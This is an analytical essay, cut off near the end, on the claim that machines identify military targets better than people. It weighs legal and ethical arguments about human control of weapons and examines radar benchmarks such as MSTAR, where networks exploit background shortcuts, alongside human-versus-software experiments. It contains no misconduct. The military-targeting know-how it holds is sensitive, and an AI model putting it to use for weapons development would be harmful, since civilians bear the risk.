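# Evidence that machines identify military targets better than people, and the limits of checking it

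## What the claim says and who makes it

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that finds and labels possible military targets in sensor data, such as a tank in drone video or a missile launcher in a radar image. Engineers have worked on it since the 1960s. In *Increasing complexity*, a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, Kayser and Pletsch (2023) trace ATR methods from the statistical pattern-matching of the 1970s to recent neural networks, which learn what a vehicle looks like from thousands of example pictures. When they wrote, most weapons with ATR still had an operator who approved each attack, though they noted that removing that step would be technically easy.

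The best-known American programme in this field is Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 to apply AI to surveillance imagery and targeting. It covers both automatic target recognition (ATR) models and Maven Smart System, the software officers use to review what those models detect and to order strikes, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

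Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether the law should require human control over such weapons. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that the draft before delegates in Geneva in March 2026 proposed "context appropriate human judgment and control" over systems that identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. In November the states' review conference ended without opening treaty negotiations. Løvold (2026) recounted in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" and that delegates agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

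One objection to such a requirement appeals to the safety of civilians. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Machines identify military targets more accurately than people do, or soon will.
2. More accurate identification means that fewer people die by mistake.
3. Therefore a rule that requires human control over lethal force can cost lives.

Those two premises are not enough to support the conclusion. A rule on human control does not forbid the software, since an army can obey the rule by having a person check what the software proposes. The relevant comparison is therefore between the machine alone and a person working with it. A machine could easily beat an unaided soldier, while a soldier using the machine did better still. Anyone who argues for the conclusion has to show that the person adds nothing or makes the results worse.

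### The case from Arkin to Heller

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, made the argument early. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he calls soldiers' ethical record in battle "rather dismal" and gives six reasons to hope that robots could do better. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when the identification is doubtful. Its sensors should in time surpass human sight. It has no anger or fear. It need not fall into "scenario fulfillment", the habit of bending new information to fit an expectation, which Arkin connects with the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It can combine information from more sources, and do so faster than a person can. Robots that serve alongside soldiers could also report the soldiers' violations.

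Only some of these reasons concern recognition. Better sensors and faster fusion of sources would help a machine identify objects, but a robot that held fire when in doubt could spare more civilians even if it recognised objects no better than a soldier does.

Arkin wrote that if robots came to follow the law of war better than people, there might be a moral imperative to use them. He compared this with Human Rights Watch's position that armies should use precision-guided munitions in cities. But he expected robots to reach that standard "not soon and not easily", and only in narrow, well-bounded situations. He listed target discrimination among the unsolved problems, described his own laboratory's prototype as a proof of concept tested only in simulation, and supported a moratorium. The paper reports no measurements comparing a machine's performance with a soldier's.

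Nine years later that measurement still did not exist. In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller, both at the University of Copenhagen's Centre for Military Studies, complained that optimists and pessimists agreed on the question, whether machines can comply with the law better than soldiers, but then argued almost entirely about the machines. They proposed six research steps. For each legal principle, researchers would list the mental tasks that compliance requires, measure how well machines now do them, and project how far machines will improve. They would also measure soldiers on the same tasks, ask whether soldiers can improve too, and map the situations in which each does better.

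Trabucco and Heller tried the method on two cases. In the first, an attacker sees a civilian truck carrying building supplies. In the second, which happened in Afghanistan, women were cutting grass with metal sickles near the site of earlier attacks. American soldiers mistook the sickles for guns, and mistook the women for men because they had used their headscarves to carry the grass. The soldiers killed one and injured four, all aged between six and seventeen. Trabucco and Heller think a machine might eventually do better in cases like these, but they call their own analysis "impressionistic" and say that nobody can settle the matter without the research. They also argue that if autonomous weapons proved better at sparing civilians in some situation, states that owned them would have a legal duty to use them there, because the law already obliges attackers to take all feasible precautions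 in choosing their means of attack.

The fullest statement of the argument came a year later in Heller's *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023). Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) had argued that telling a fearful civilian from a threatening combatant requires an understanding of intentions, which robots lack. Heller first responds that distinction, the legal duty to attack only combatants and military objectives, depends mostly on what an observer can see. Soldiers wear uniforms. A soldier who surrenders by raising his hands or waving a white flag gains protection by that act, whatever he intends. A civilian who fires at troops loses protection because of the firing. On this account, a large part of distinction is object recognition, which Heller thinks machines already do well.

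Heller's evidence here is thin. He cites a Chinese company's system that sorted photographs of consumer goods into a thousand categories with 94.78% accuracy, about the human level, and a security product that recognises certain weapon types with "nearly 95% certainty". Neither figure comes from a battlefield, and he cites no test comparing either product with soldiers. The second figure is also unclear, because his earlier paper with Trabucco gives it as 95 percent *accuracy*, for people walking through a doorway or turnstile. Accuracy and certainty differ, since a program can assign 95% certainty to a wrong answer.

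Heller gives much more evidence about people than about machines. He reports simulated combat exercises in which stress impaired Army Rangers and Navy SEALs more than alcohol intoxication does, and an experiment in which anxiety nearly doubled police officers' rate of wrong decisions about whether to shoot, to almost 20%. He also cites stereotyping, anger, tiredness and groupthink as sources of error, and finds little sign that training removes them. These laboratory and training results show that people err under pressure, but not whether a machine would err less, because the researchers did not run a machine through the same tests.

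Heller also argues that human supervisors tend to accept whatever the machine proposes, and that they check it less as it becomes more reliable. If warned about this, they may become too distrustful and override correct information. His example is again the Vincennes, whose operators ignored data from their own combat system showing that the airliner was climbing. He would therefore replace control during battle with "meaningful human certification", a term from the engineer M.L. Cummings. Before the fighting, people would choose a lawful class of target and make sure that the weapon can perform the mission at least as well as human soldiers. The second task requires the comparison that Trabucco and Heller had found missing, so certification depends on evidence that nobody had gathered.

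Others make the claim more loosely. Kayser and Pletsch quote Ukrainian software engineers who told Forbes that their system was "far better than a human operator at spotting vehicles below". *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a paper in the Royal Air Force's journal, accepts that a human should make the final lethal decision for now but doubts that this can or should continue. *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, a philosophical paper against a ban, calls for such weapons to meet special standards of reliability, particularly on distinction. That requirement leaves open what test would show that they meet the standards and who has to run it.

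### What the critics dispute

Kayser and Pletsch accept that software can search hours of drone footage far faster than an analyst, and that it may free people for the decisions that matter. Their objection starts from the law, which applies to humans. The person who launches an attack must be able to predict its effects and explain them afterwards. ATR makes that difficult because the software has no concept of a tank. It compares sensor data with a target profile, a set of conditions that triggers force, and objects other than tanks may meet those conditions. If the software uses a neural network, the user may not know what the conditions are.

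A high average score does not answer this objection, since a commander who knows that a weapon is right 95 times in 100 still does not know which objects in a particular village will trigger it. Kayser and Pletsch therefore want limits on the time and area of use, and narrow profiles, which states could limit to objects that are military by nature. They would prohibit profiles of people, partly because a person's legal status changes with conduct and partly on grounds of dignity, an argument that does not depend on accuracy. Their report also cites an ATR specialist who says that trained people far outperform machines at tasks that need judgment and common sense. That comparison dates from 2023 or earlier, so it is weak evidence about the systems of late 2026.

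Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University, challenges the use of the word "accuracy". Her *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020) describes mounting evidence against American claims of precision in counterterrorism strikes, and treats Project Maven as a further automation of the same operations. She writes elsewhere that automated analysis "in the name of accuracy" can only worsen operations that rely on profiling. Peace Science Digest's *Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Counterterrorism and the Inescapable Fog of (Endless) War* summarises her argument as a criticism of the criteria for who counts as a threat. If an army treats a man as a target because of whom he associates with, software that applied this criterion perfectly would score 100% and could still pick out a civilian. Heller could reply, correctly, that a human analyst with the same criterion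 would pick out the same man. That also means a better score would bring no humanitarian gain in operations of this kind.

### Three claims that share one sentence

Much of the disagreement comes from the sentence "machines identify targets better than people", which can carry at least three meanings.

The most modest version of the claim is that machines label objects better than people do, so that a machine would more often recognize a tank in the same image when there is one. A laboratory can test this by having people and software label the same images under the same conditions, then comparing their answers with trustworthy labels. The Ukrainian engineers' remark about spotting vehicles is a claim of this kind.

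The claim can also be read more strongly, to mean that machines are better than people at telling lawful targets from unlawful ones. Images labelled "truck" cannot test that, because whether a truck is a lawful target may depend on what it carries. A test would need cases in which someone has independently established what each object or person was, and in which lawyers have judged what an attacker could have known at the time. It would also need many hard cases, such as farmers with tools that look like rifles, because easy ones would make both machines and soldiers look more accurate than they are.

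The argument against human control depends on a third reading, that using the machine leads to fewer wrongful deaths. Showing this requires evidence of who died and what would have happened without the machine. The number of wrongful deaths depends on the number of strikes as well as the error in each. CSIS reports that Maven Smart System helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. If the number of strikes rises tenfold, wrongful deaths per strike must fall by nine-tenths to keep the total the same. Heller regards a related worry as the most persuasive objection to autonomous weapons, that democratic states may find it easier to start a war if war causes fewer casualties.

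No reading of the claim implies another. A machine could label vehicles very accurately and still cause more deaths because its users strike more often. Arkin's cautious robot could reduce deaths while labelling no better than a soldier.

### From the sensor to the strike

The readings diverge because recognition is a chain, and a test usually covers only part of it. Trabucco and Heller's truck shows the links.

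The process starts with a sensor, which may be a video camera, an infrared camera, or synthetic aperture radar, which forms images of the ground by day or night and through cloud. Later steps cannot recover anything the sensor misses. In the next step, detection, the software marks a patch of the image as something other than road or field. Classification then determines what kind of thing it is, first a vehicle rather than a gun emplacement, then a truck rather than a tank. Identification determines its exact type or whose it is, in this case a civilian truck rather than an army one.

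A system could get all of this right without establishing whether an attack would be lawful. The truck becomes a military objective if it carries ammunition for the enemy but remains a civilian object if it carries building supplies, and its outline may be the same in both cases. That question has to be answered in the decision, which also requires weighing the harm to people nearby. The strike comes last and can go wrong even after a correct decision, because the missile may hit the wrong house or a family may be on a road that was empty a minute earlier.

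Errors at each step compound. Suppose a system detects 95% of enemy trucks, classifies 90% of the detected ones correctly, and identifies 90% of those correctly. It then gets 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%, of all the trucks right. A developer who publishes only the 90% classification score reports that step accurately but leaves out the losses at the other two.

### Why one accuracy figure cannot rank two systems

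Even for a single link, "accuracy" can hide what matters most. In an invented test of 1,000 vehicles, 100 are military and 900 are civilian. Two systems flag the vehicles they classify as military. A confusion matrix sets out the four possible results: real targets flagged, real targets missed, civilian vehicles wrongly flagged, and civilian vehicles correctly left alone. The first four rows of the table give these counts, and the other rows are calculated from them.

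| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Military, flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Military, missed | 10 | 40 |
| Civilian, wrongly flagged | 40 | 10 |
| Civilian, left alone | 860 | 890 |
| Accuracy (correct answers out of 1,000) | 95% | 95% |
| Sensitivity (share of real targets flagged) | 90% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate (share of non-targets flagged) | 4.4% | 1.1% |
| Precision (share of flagged items that are targets) | 69% | 86% |

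Both systems score 95% for accuracy. If a strike followed every flag, A would hit 40 civilian vehicles and B would hit 10, but B would let four times as many military vehicles through. With these numbers, A is better only if one missed target does more harm than one attack on a civilian vehicle, and no statistic can settle that. Accuracy can mislead even more when targets are rare. A program that flagged nothing would score 90% on the same test, because nine in ten vehicles are civilian. Precision also changes with the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything in view.

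A and B could also be the same software set to different thresholds. A recognition program usually gives each object a score, and someone chooses the threshold, called the operating point, above which the program raises a flag. Lowering the threshold catches more targets but raises more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold gives a curve, and one system is clearly better than another only where its curve lies above the other's. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the threshold the user picks.

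People have operating points too. In the shooting experiments that Heller describes, participants had to decide quickly whether a man held a gun or a harmless object such as a phone. They needed less certainty to shoot when the man was Black, although his race did not affect how well they told guns from phones. A test of recognition alone would have missed this bias.

A fair comparison of soldier and machine therefore needs the sensitivity and false-alarm rate of both. The soldier's two rates give a point on the same graph as the machine's curve. If the point lies below the curve, the machine can match the soldier's false-alarm rate and catch more targets. If it lies above, the soldier is the better judge on that test, whatever the accuracy figures are. Heller cites two scores near 95% but gives neither the sensitivity nor the false-alarm rate for them, so a reader cannot tell whether they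 describe something like system A or system B.

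## What recognition scores on public datasets measure

Most of the recognition scores that outsiders can check come from public benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labelled images on which different teams run their software. The usual benchmark for vehicles seen by radar is MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), which the US Air Force Research Laboratory, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and Sandia National Laboratories produced in 1995 and 1996. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of the studies on ATR with synthetic aperture radar still rely on MSTAR. Neural networks now correctly label about 99% of the images in its standard test, which show real military vehicles. That is higher than either of the figures Heller cites.

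### How MSTAR is made and scored

The makers of MSTAR parked vehicles on grass, recorded them from every side with airborne radar, and cropped the images into small squares called chips, each centered on one vehicle. The standard test uses ten types of vehicle: the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, the BTR-60 and BTR-70 personnel carriers, the BRDM-2 scout car, the 2S1 self-propelled howitzer, the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun, the ZIL-131 truck and the D7 bulldozer.

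A network trains on chips taken with the radar pointed 17 degrees below the horizontal (the depression angle) and is tested on chips taken at 15 degrees. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, used 3,671 chips for training and 3,203 for testing. The network has to pick one of the ten vehicle names for each test chip, so guessing would score about 10%.

The training and test images in MSTAR are very alike, because their angles differ by only two degrees and they can show the same vehicle. *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Ramirez, Overman and colleagues, 2026) lists one serial number for each vehicle type in its version of the dataset, covering both training and test images. Its T-72 is a single tank, number A64, which supplied 299 training images and 274 test images. A good score on these images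 shows that software can recognise that tank again, but it is weaker evidence that the software can recognise T-72s in general, which carry different equipment and damage.

The people around the original programme knew that this was the easy case. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996), a tutorial on harder tests, pointed out that software which matches new images against measured examples is limited to the situations in those examples. Ross and Mossing (1999) described how the programme ran its evaluations and listed a better understanding of independence in testing among its lessons. Researchers have since devised more than fifty test set-ups from the same images, but the 99% figure comes from the standard one.

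### What the test leaves out

A complete recognition system must do much more. *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System* (Novak et al., 1993) describes one built at Lincoln Laboratory in Massachusetts. A prescreener searched a large radar image for bright spots that might be targets. A discriminator then rejected false alarms from natural clutter (clutter means echoes from anything other than a target). Finally, a classifier rejected man-made objects that were not targets and sorted the rest into tanks, personnel carriers and howitzers.

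The vehicle in each MSTAR chip has already been found and centred, so the test covers only the stage after the discriminator. Every chip in the standard test contains one of the ten vehicle types, so the classifier never has to reject anything.

This matters a great deal when most objects in view are harmless. In the earlier example of 100 military and 900 civilian vehicles, if the military ones all belong to MSTAR's ten types, a network that scores 99% on the benchmark would name about 99 of them correctly. It would also give each of the 900 civilian vehicles one of the ten names, because its list has no entry for "something else", so its precision would be 10%. An engineer would normally have the system give no name when its confidence is below a threshold, but the standard score doesn't measure how well that would work.

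The ten types include no cars or buses, and the chips contain no people, so the test doesn't show whether software can tell a fighter from a civilian. It also involves no enemy trying to hide the vehicles, which stand in the open on flat grass. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Novak et al. did score camouflaged and uncamouflaged targets separately.

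The benchmark does have one advantage that battlefields rarely offer. The makers parked the vehicles themselves, so they knew what each one was.

### Scores without the vehicle

Even on this narrow task, a method can score well without recognising the vehicles. Several ATR methods scored well on MSTAR by exploiting the ground around each vehicle, which was identical in the training and test images. Shaya credits this finding to two papers by R. Schumacher, one with K. Rosenbach in 2004 and one with J. Schiller in 2005, years before neural networks became the dominant approach. The papers warned against extrapolating the results to real conditions.

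*Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) explains that the MSTAR images of one vehicle type often all have the same background. If every training image of a T-72 shows the same patch of grass, the grass identifies the class as reliably as the tank does, and a program that has learned this shortcut will pass a test that shows the same grass. The vehicle's brightness relative to the ground can also reveal its type. *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) found that this ratio follows similar curves in the training and test sets. When the researchers varied the ratio at random, the background contributed less, but large networks still learned from it. They describe the resulting features as "incorrect but valid for biased datasets".

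Shaya, who works at a software company and at Arizona State University, measured the effect again with a modern network. This was ConvNeXt-Small, which had already learned general visual features from photographs. Shaya trained and tested it on four kinds of input:

- the full chip;
- the background only, with a square centred on the vehicle set to zero;
- the vehicle only, with everything outside that square set to zero;
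- the mask position only, a plain map of where the square lay, with no radar data at all.

The square was the same size on every chip in a run, so the vehicle's size could not be inferred from it. The mask-position input tests whether a vehicle's type can be predicted from its position in the image, which is possible in datasets where vehicles sit off-centre. Shaya adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels, so that the hidden pixels would not affect their brightness. Every result is the average of three runs with different random seeds.

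The network scored 99.1% on full MSTAR chips. Shaya then set the central 96 by 96 pixels of each 128-pixel chip to zero, leaving only a 16-pixel-wide border of ground. The network still identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, about seven times the rate of guessing.

The class information seems to lie all through the ground, not just in any surviving trace of the vehicle, such as its radar shadow. Heiligers and Huizing did report 77.0% accuracy from shadows alone in 2018. But a smaller square of 64 pixels, which would leave much more of any shadow in view, gave almost the same score as the larger one, 74.9%. A small network that Shaya trained from scratch scored 39.9% even when the frame was only eight pixels wide.

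These runs measure how much information about the vehicle the background contains. They do not show how much an ordinary network relies on that information, since a network trained on full chips might learn mainly from the vehicle and largely ignore the background. Shaya cites other experiments that test this more directly. Belloni and colleagues took a classifier that scored 98% on full chips and removed the ground from the test images. Accuracy fell to 33%, almost as low as when they hid the vehicle instead (27%). Part of that fall may have occurred because the network had never been trained on blanked-out images. Geng and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing the ground in the test images with other ground, and accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%. The networks in these studies therefore depended heavily on the background.

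Besides the ground, a model may use differences in how images were collected or compressed as a shortcut. Ramirez and colleagues trained a model that combines language and vision to name eleven MSTAR objects, the ten vehicles and a geometric test shape. Most of its errors were confusions between the BMP-2 and the BTR-70. Images of those two came from a 1995 collection at Redstone Arsenal in Alabama, while most of the others came from Eglin Air Force Base in Florida a year later. They were also the only ones the team had converted to JPEG with a separate tool. Ramirez and colleagues suspect that the model learned the compression, or something else peculiar to that collection. If they are right, the model used those cues to narrow the choice to two vehicles, and made most of its errors when it had to tell the two apart by their radar returns.

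### ATRNet-STAR and the same shortcut

Liu and colleagues, at China's National University of Defense Technology, call MSTAR saturated, meaning that scores are so close to 100% that the benchmark can hardly show whether a new method is better than an old one. A network with 99.1% accuracy makes about 29 errors on Shaya's 3,203 test chips, so a better network has almost no room to improve the score. Liu and colleagues add that results under such ideal conditions cannot show that the recognition problem is solved. Zhou and colleagues also describe MSTAR results as near saturation, but their opinion is hardly independent, because several people worked on both papers.

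Their replacement took nearly two years to make. A drone carried the radar over 40 types of civilian vehicle (13 cars, 8 buses and vans, 15 trucks and 4 special vehicles) in city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare-soil settings. It recorded them at four depression angles from 15 to 60 degrees and in two radar bands. The team placed vehicles off-centre in the chips, and nearby trees or buildings partly hide some of them. The published total of 194,324 images includes each one twice, in two coordinate systems, as Shaya points out. The dataset therefore has about 97,000 distinct images, nearly seven times as many as MSTAR, though Liu and colleagues claim ten times.

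The makers' standard split assigns 70% of the images to training and 30% to testing at random, which undoes some of the benefit of the dataset's variety. Shaya notes that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are near-duplicates, and that random division puts them on both sides of the split. The radar also recorded each vehicle in four polarisations (orientations of the radio wave), and each counts as a separate image. A test image may therefore closely match a training image of the same vehicle on the same patch of ground. The best networks in the makers' own tests reached 96.0% and 96.4% on this split, so scores on the dataset, which was meant to replace a saturated benchmark, were already close to the maximum when it appeared.

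Shaya applied the same masks to ATRNet-STAR, with a square of 80 pixels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. It includes a second network, a foundation model called SARATR-X. Its makers first trained it to fill in hidden parts of about 180,000 radar images, without labels for any particular task.

| Input | MSTAR, ConvNeXt | MSTAR, SARATR-X | ATRNet-STAR, ConvNeXt | ATRNet-STAR, SARATR-X |
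|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full chip | 99.1 | 99.1 | 90.8 | 91.3 |
| Background only | 73.3 | 79.2 | 63.3 | 67.5 |
| Vehicle only | 98.5 | not reported | 87.3 | not reported |
| Mask position only | not applicable | not applicable | 5.2 | not reported |
| Guessing | 10.0 | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

With the vehicle removed, ConvNeXt still classified images correctly among 40 types 63.3% of the time, 25 times the rate of guessing. Position alone gave 5.2% accuracy, so it explains very little of this result. The full-chip score of 90.8% is lower than the makers' 96.0% for a network of the same family because Shaya used at most 800 training images per type.

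SARATR-X, which was pretrained on radar images, scored higher from the background than ConvNeXt, which was pretrained on photographs. The gap was about six points on MSTAR and four on ATRNet-STAR, and it appeared in every run. The two scored almost the same on full chips, so the ordinary benchmark score did not show the difference. Shaya suggests that learning to fill in hidden parts of radar images teaches a network a great deal about the texture of terrain, but this explanation is untested. The comparison covers one foundation model with one training recipe, and a different recipe might narrow the gap.

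### How much the vehicle alone can do

Vehicle-only scores are nearly as high as full-chip scores, at 98.5% against 99.1% on MSTAR and 87.3% against 90.8% on ATRNet-STAR. The vehicle therefore carries enough information to identify its type, and networks can learn to use it. Defenders of the benchmarks can reasonably argue that the background is a redundant clue that a developer could remove.

The reply is stronger for MSTAR than for ATRNet-STAR. "Vehicle only" in these experiments means a square that also contains some ground. In ATRNet-STAR, half of the vehicles fit in a box of about 45 by 45 pixels, roughly a third of the 80-pixel square, so some of the 87.3% may come from the ground next to the vehicle. For MSTAR, Heiligers and Huizing ran a stricter test, cutting out each vehicle along its outline, and still got 97.2%.

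So a network can recognise these ten vehicles from the vehicles themselves under these conditions. A 99% score doesn't show that a particular network does so, because a network could get the same score without doing so. To find out, a developer has to run the controls. Shaya says these take two extra training runs per setting and recommends that papers print the results beside every accuracy figure.

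The difference matters when the background changes. When Shaya trained ConvNeXt on the two simple scenes of ATRNet-STAR and tested it on the other three, accuracy was 22.8%. It rose to 30.8% when the network's input was only the square around the vehicle.

### What a score of 99% supports

A 99% score on MSTAR's standard test means that the software correctly names the type of vehicle in a centred radar image about 99 times in 100. The vehicle is certain to be one of ten known types, and the image comes from the same collection as the training images and was taken at almost the same angle. Comparing that score with a soldier's or an analyst's would require people to label the same images, and none of the scores above comes with a human score.

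The score is still useful to engineers. Milligan (2026), in *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, recommends MSTAR for developing and debugging models but calls it a poor dataset for validating their robustness in operation. The distinction is sensible, but Milligan's own experiment does not support it, because it reports ATRNet-STAR results for tanks and howitzers, and that dataset contains only civilian vehicles. A benchmark this easy works better as a minimum requirement. Software that failed on MSTAR would be a poor candidate for anything harder, but a buyer learns little from a pass, since a network can get three-quarters of the way there using the grass in the background.

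A newer kind of software, the language-and-vision model of Ramirez and colleagues, reached 98% on their eleven objects, but they warn that this figure comes from the best of several saved versions, chosen by its score on the test set. The five versions saved after the first pass through the data averaged 95.8%, and the last of them sometimes answered with vehicles that do not exist, such as a "D-214". In a separate experiment that taught the model to write short descriptions of the vehicles, three complete runs averaged 97.7%. These are strong results for a general-purpose model with little extra training, but they come from the same chips, so they add no evidence about searching a landscape or rejecting a civilian lorry.

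The most relevant test for the argument about human control would mix military and civilian vehicles and count how often software mistook one for the other. Neither dataset is enough alone, since MSTAR has no ordinary civilian traffic and ATRNet-STAR has no military vehicles. Liu and colleagues combined the two into a test with 50 vehicle types, on which the best of ten methods scored 85.2%. But the military images came from an American aircraft in the 1990s, and the civilian ones came from a Chinese drone about thirty years later, with a radar that resolves details about half the size. A network could therefore separate military from civilian vehicles using differences between the two sets of images, without learning what makes a vehicle military.

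## How well people do the same task

Software is better than people at finding military targets only if people score worse on the same images. Few researchers have published human scores for that comparison, and most of those who did worked before neural networks became dominant in the field. Their machine results are out of date, but their human results still show how much a person's score depends on the terrain, the sensor and the time available.

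### Experiments with radar and infrared images

*Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997) reports an experiment in which twelve volunteers at an American air base looked for a Soviet Scud missile launcher in images from a fighter's radar. Every image contained the launcher, a German truck that resembled it and a communications van. The volunteers clicked where they thought the launcher was and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Nine had searched radar images in earlier studies, but none had used radar on operations. They saw 180 images twice, once plain and once with four boxes, known as cues, that software had placed over suspicious patches.

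The images came from three sites in Florida with different amounts of clutter.

| Site | Correct, no cues | Correct, with cues | Confidence, no cues | Confidence, with cues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 95% | 94% | 5.1 | 5.0 |
| Road beside a wood | 80% | 83% | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Scattered pines | 63% | 62% | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| All sites | 79% | 79% | 4.1 | 4.4 |

The cues made the volunteers more confident, but not more accurate or faster. They took about five and a half seconds per image with or without the cues. Their confidence rose most on the images with pines, where their accuracy did not improve. This suggests that a person checking a machine's proposals may become more confident without judging them any better.

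The quality of the cues seemed to matter a lot. Volunteers found the launcher 88% of the time when the boxes covered all three vehicles, and 71% of the time when all four boxes missed them, which happened in a third of the images. See and colleagues conclude that entirely false cues are worse than none. Their comparison does not quite establish this, because they compared the 71%, from 60 images, with the unaided average for all 180. The images in which the software missed every vehicle may have been harder for people as well.

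Even the plain 79% is a narrow measure of human performance. Every image held a launcher, so the experiment gives no false-alarm rate, and nobody scored the software on its own. In earlier experiments, cues did improve accuracy when the software made few mistakes. See and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Jauer and colleagues in which people picked the right target 67% of the time without software. They did no better with software that raised three false alarms per image, but reached 90% when it raised only one.

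Ewing, Redding and Kettler (2007), in *Human target detection performance using synthetic-aperture radar imagery in a quasi-operational context*, tested image analysts under conditions as close as they could make them to real surveillance work. They plotted the analysts' detections against their false alarms, which is the kind of curve needed for a fair comparison with software. Two properties of the image, the clutter around the target and its contrast with the background, explained most of the variation in how often the analysts detected it. This fits the Florida results, and it means that a human score from open ground is a poor guide to how well the same people would do in woodland.

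Weber (2005), in *Comparison of human observer and algorithmic target detection*, tested people and software on the same infrared images of vehicles and other ground targets in natural surroundings. The images ranged from easy to very difficult. The algorithm, which a US Army laboratory used as a benchmark, found most of the targets that people found. But it raised many more false alarms at any useful setting, and its confidence was a poor guide to whether it was right. This makes the false alarms hard to reduce, because raising the confidence threshold helps only if false alarms have lower confidence than real detections.

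Weber also found that experienced observers did not do much better than others, and that a majority vote among several people cut false alarms significantly. "Human performance" could therefore mean the performance of one tired analyst or of a panel that votes, and software might do better than the analyst but worse than the panel.

As late as 2011, James Ratches of the US Army Research Laboratory wrote in *Review of current aided/automatic target acquisition technology for military target acquisition tasks* that people's ability to discern targets was "significantly greater" than that of algorithms. His evidence was Weber's experiment, so his conclusion is not independent of Weber's. Ratches added that a person working with the software could acquire targets in about a tenth of the time a person alone needed. He also warned that false alarms in ground combat could be so frequent that an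 operator would switch the system off. He wrote that nobody could give precise data on the state of the art in an unclassified publication.

The US Air Force's scientific advisers had reached a similar view six years earlier. In *Automatic Target Recognition* (2005), a panel led by Llewellyn Dougherty called the technology "an aid to, but not a substitute for, human judgment".

Engineers of the period had already built that division of labour into their systems. In the 1990s DARPA developed SAIP, a semi-automated system for processing radar images, in which software picked out candidate targets and analysts decided what each one was. Novak, Owirka and colleagues wrote in *The Automatic Target-Recognition System in SAIP* (1997) that two analysts and a supervisor using SAIP could produce a target report within five minutes. The usual method took seven analysts and a supervisor about thirty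 minutes, so SAIP would cut the work from about 240 person-minutes to 15 or fewer.

Those figures measure labour, not accuracy. The design relied on analysts to catch the software's mistakes, which were common on coarse images. Novak and colleagues tested the classifier on a Humvee, which it should have labelled "unknown" because it was not among the ten vehicle types it could identify. At a resolution of one metre, the classifier labelled 22 of 244 images "unknown" and 145 an M113 personnel carrier. Sharper images and better processing greatly reduced such errors. SAIP's safety depended on how often an analyst looking at the same blurred image would have recognised the Humvee.

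### A search for missile sites in China

The clearest measurement of how people and a neural network search real territory comes from the University of Missouri. In *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (2017), Marcum, Davis and colleagues asked three analysts of intermediate experience to search satellite images of about 88,600 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The researchers counted 16 missile sites in the area. Fourteen were on a list they had compiled beforehand, and all three analysts found the other two sites.

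| Analyst | Hours spent | Sites found (of 16) | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77 | 15 | 0 |
| 2 | 62 | 12 | 2 |
| 3 | 42 | 14 | 0 |

Three people of similar experience had sensitivities ranging from 75% to 94%. Longer searching did not reliably help, since the fastest analyst outperformed the one who took 62 hours.

The researchers then trained a network on 94 Chinese missile sites outside the search area. In laboratory testing it classified 98.2% of images correctly. In the search area, even with a strict confidence threshold, it left 2,079 candidate locations. If all 16 real sites were among them, fewer than one candidate in a hundred was genuine. The two figures differ so much because missile sites are extremely rare in the search area, which the researchers cut into 19.7 million overlapping squares.

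After some 13 hours of computing, four novices with no experience of analysing imagery checked the software's ranked candidates in about 42 minutes on average. Their F1 score, which combines the share of sites found with the share of reports that were correct, matched the analysts' at roughly 90%. The software saved nearly all the human labour but did not improve on the human result, and without the human check its output would have been almost entirely wrong. This bears directly on the argument about control, because it compares people alone with people and software together.

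Missile sites were easy to recognise, though, because each is a fixed pattern of launch pads, often in a ring and up to 250 metres across. The researchers also counted sites whether or not missiles were there. An analyst looking for a tank under trees has much less to see. The count of 16 may also be too low, because it would leave out any site that was missing from the list and that every analyst overlooked.

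### The 84% and 60% figures

The most quoted comparison of people and machines comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that analysts working with the corps identified objects correctly about 84% of the time in tests, compared with about 60% for Maven. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg story by the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, adds that Maven's training data emphasised deserts and that its success rate dropped in other surroundings.

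The corps had been developing Maven Smart System through a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for a Georgetown University research centre, reports that soldiers practised the whole sequence from finding a possible target to firing on it. They began with simulations and finished with live rounds against practice targets. Probasco's team interviewed participants and watched one exercise, but chose not to publish details of a system still in use.

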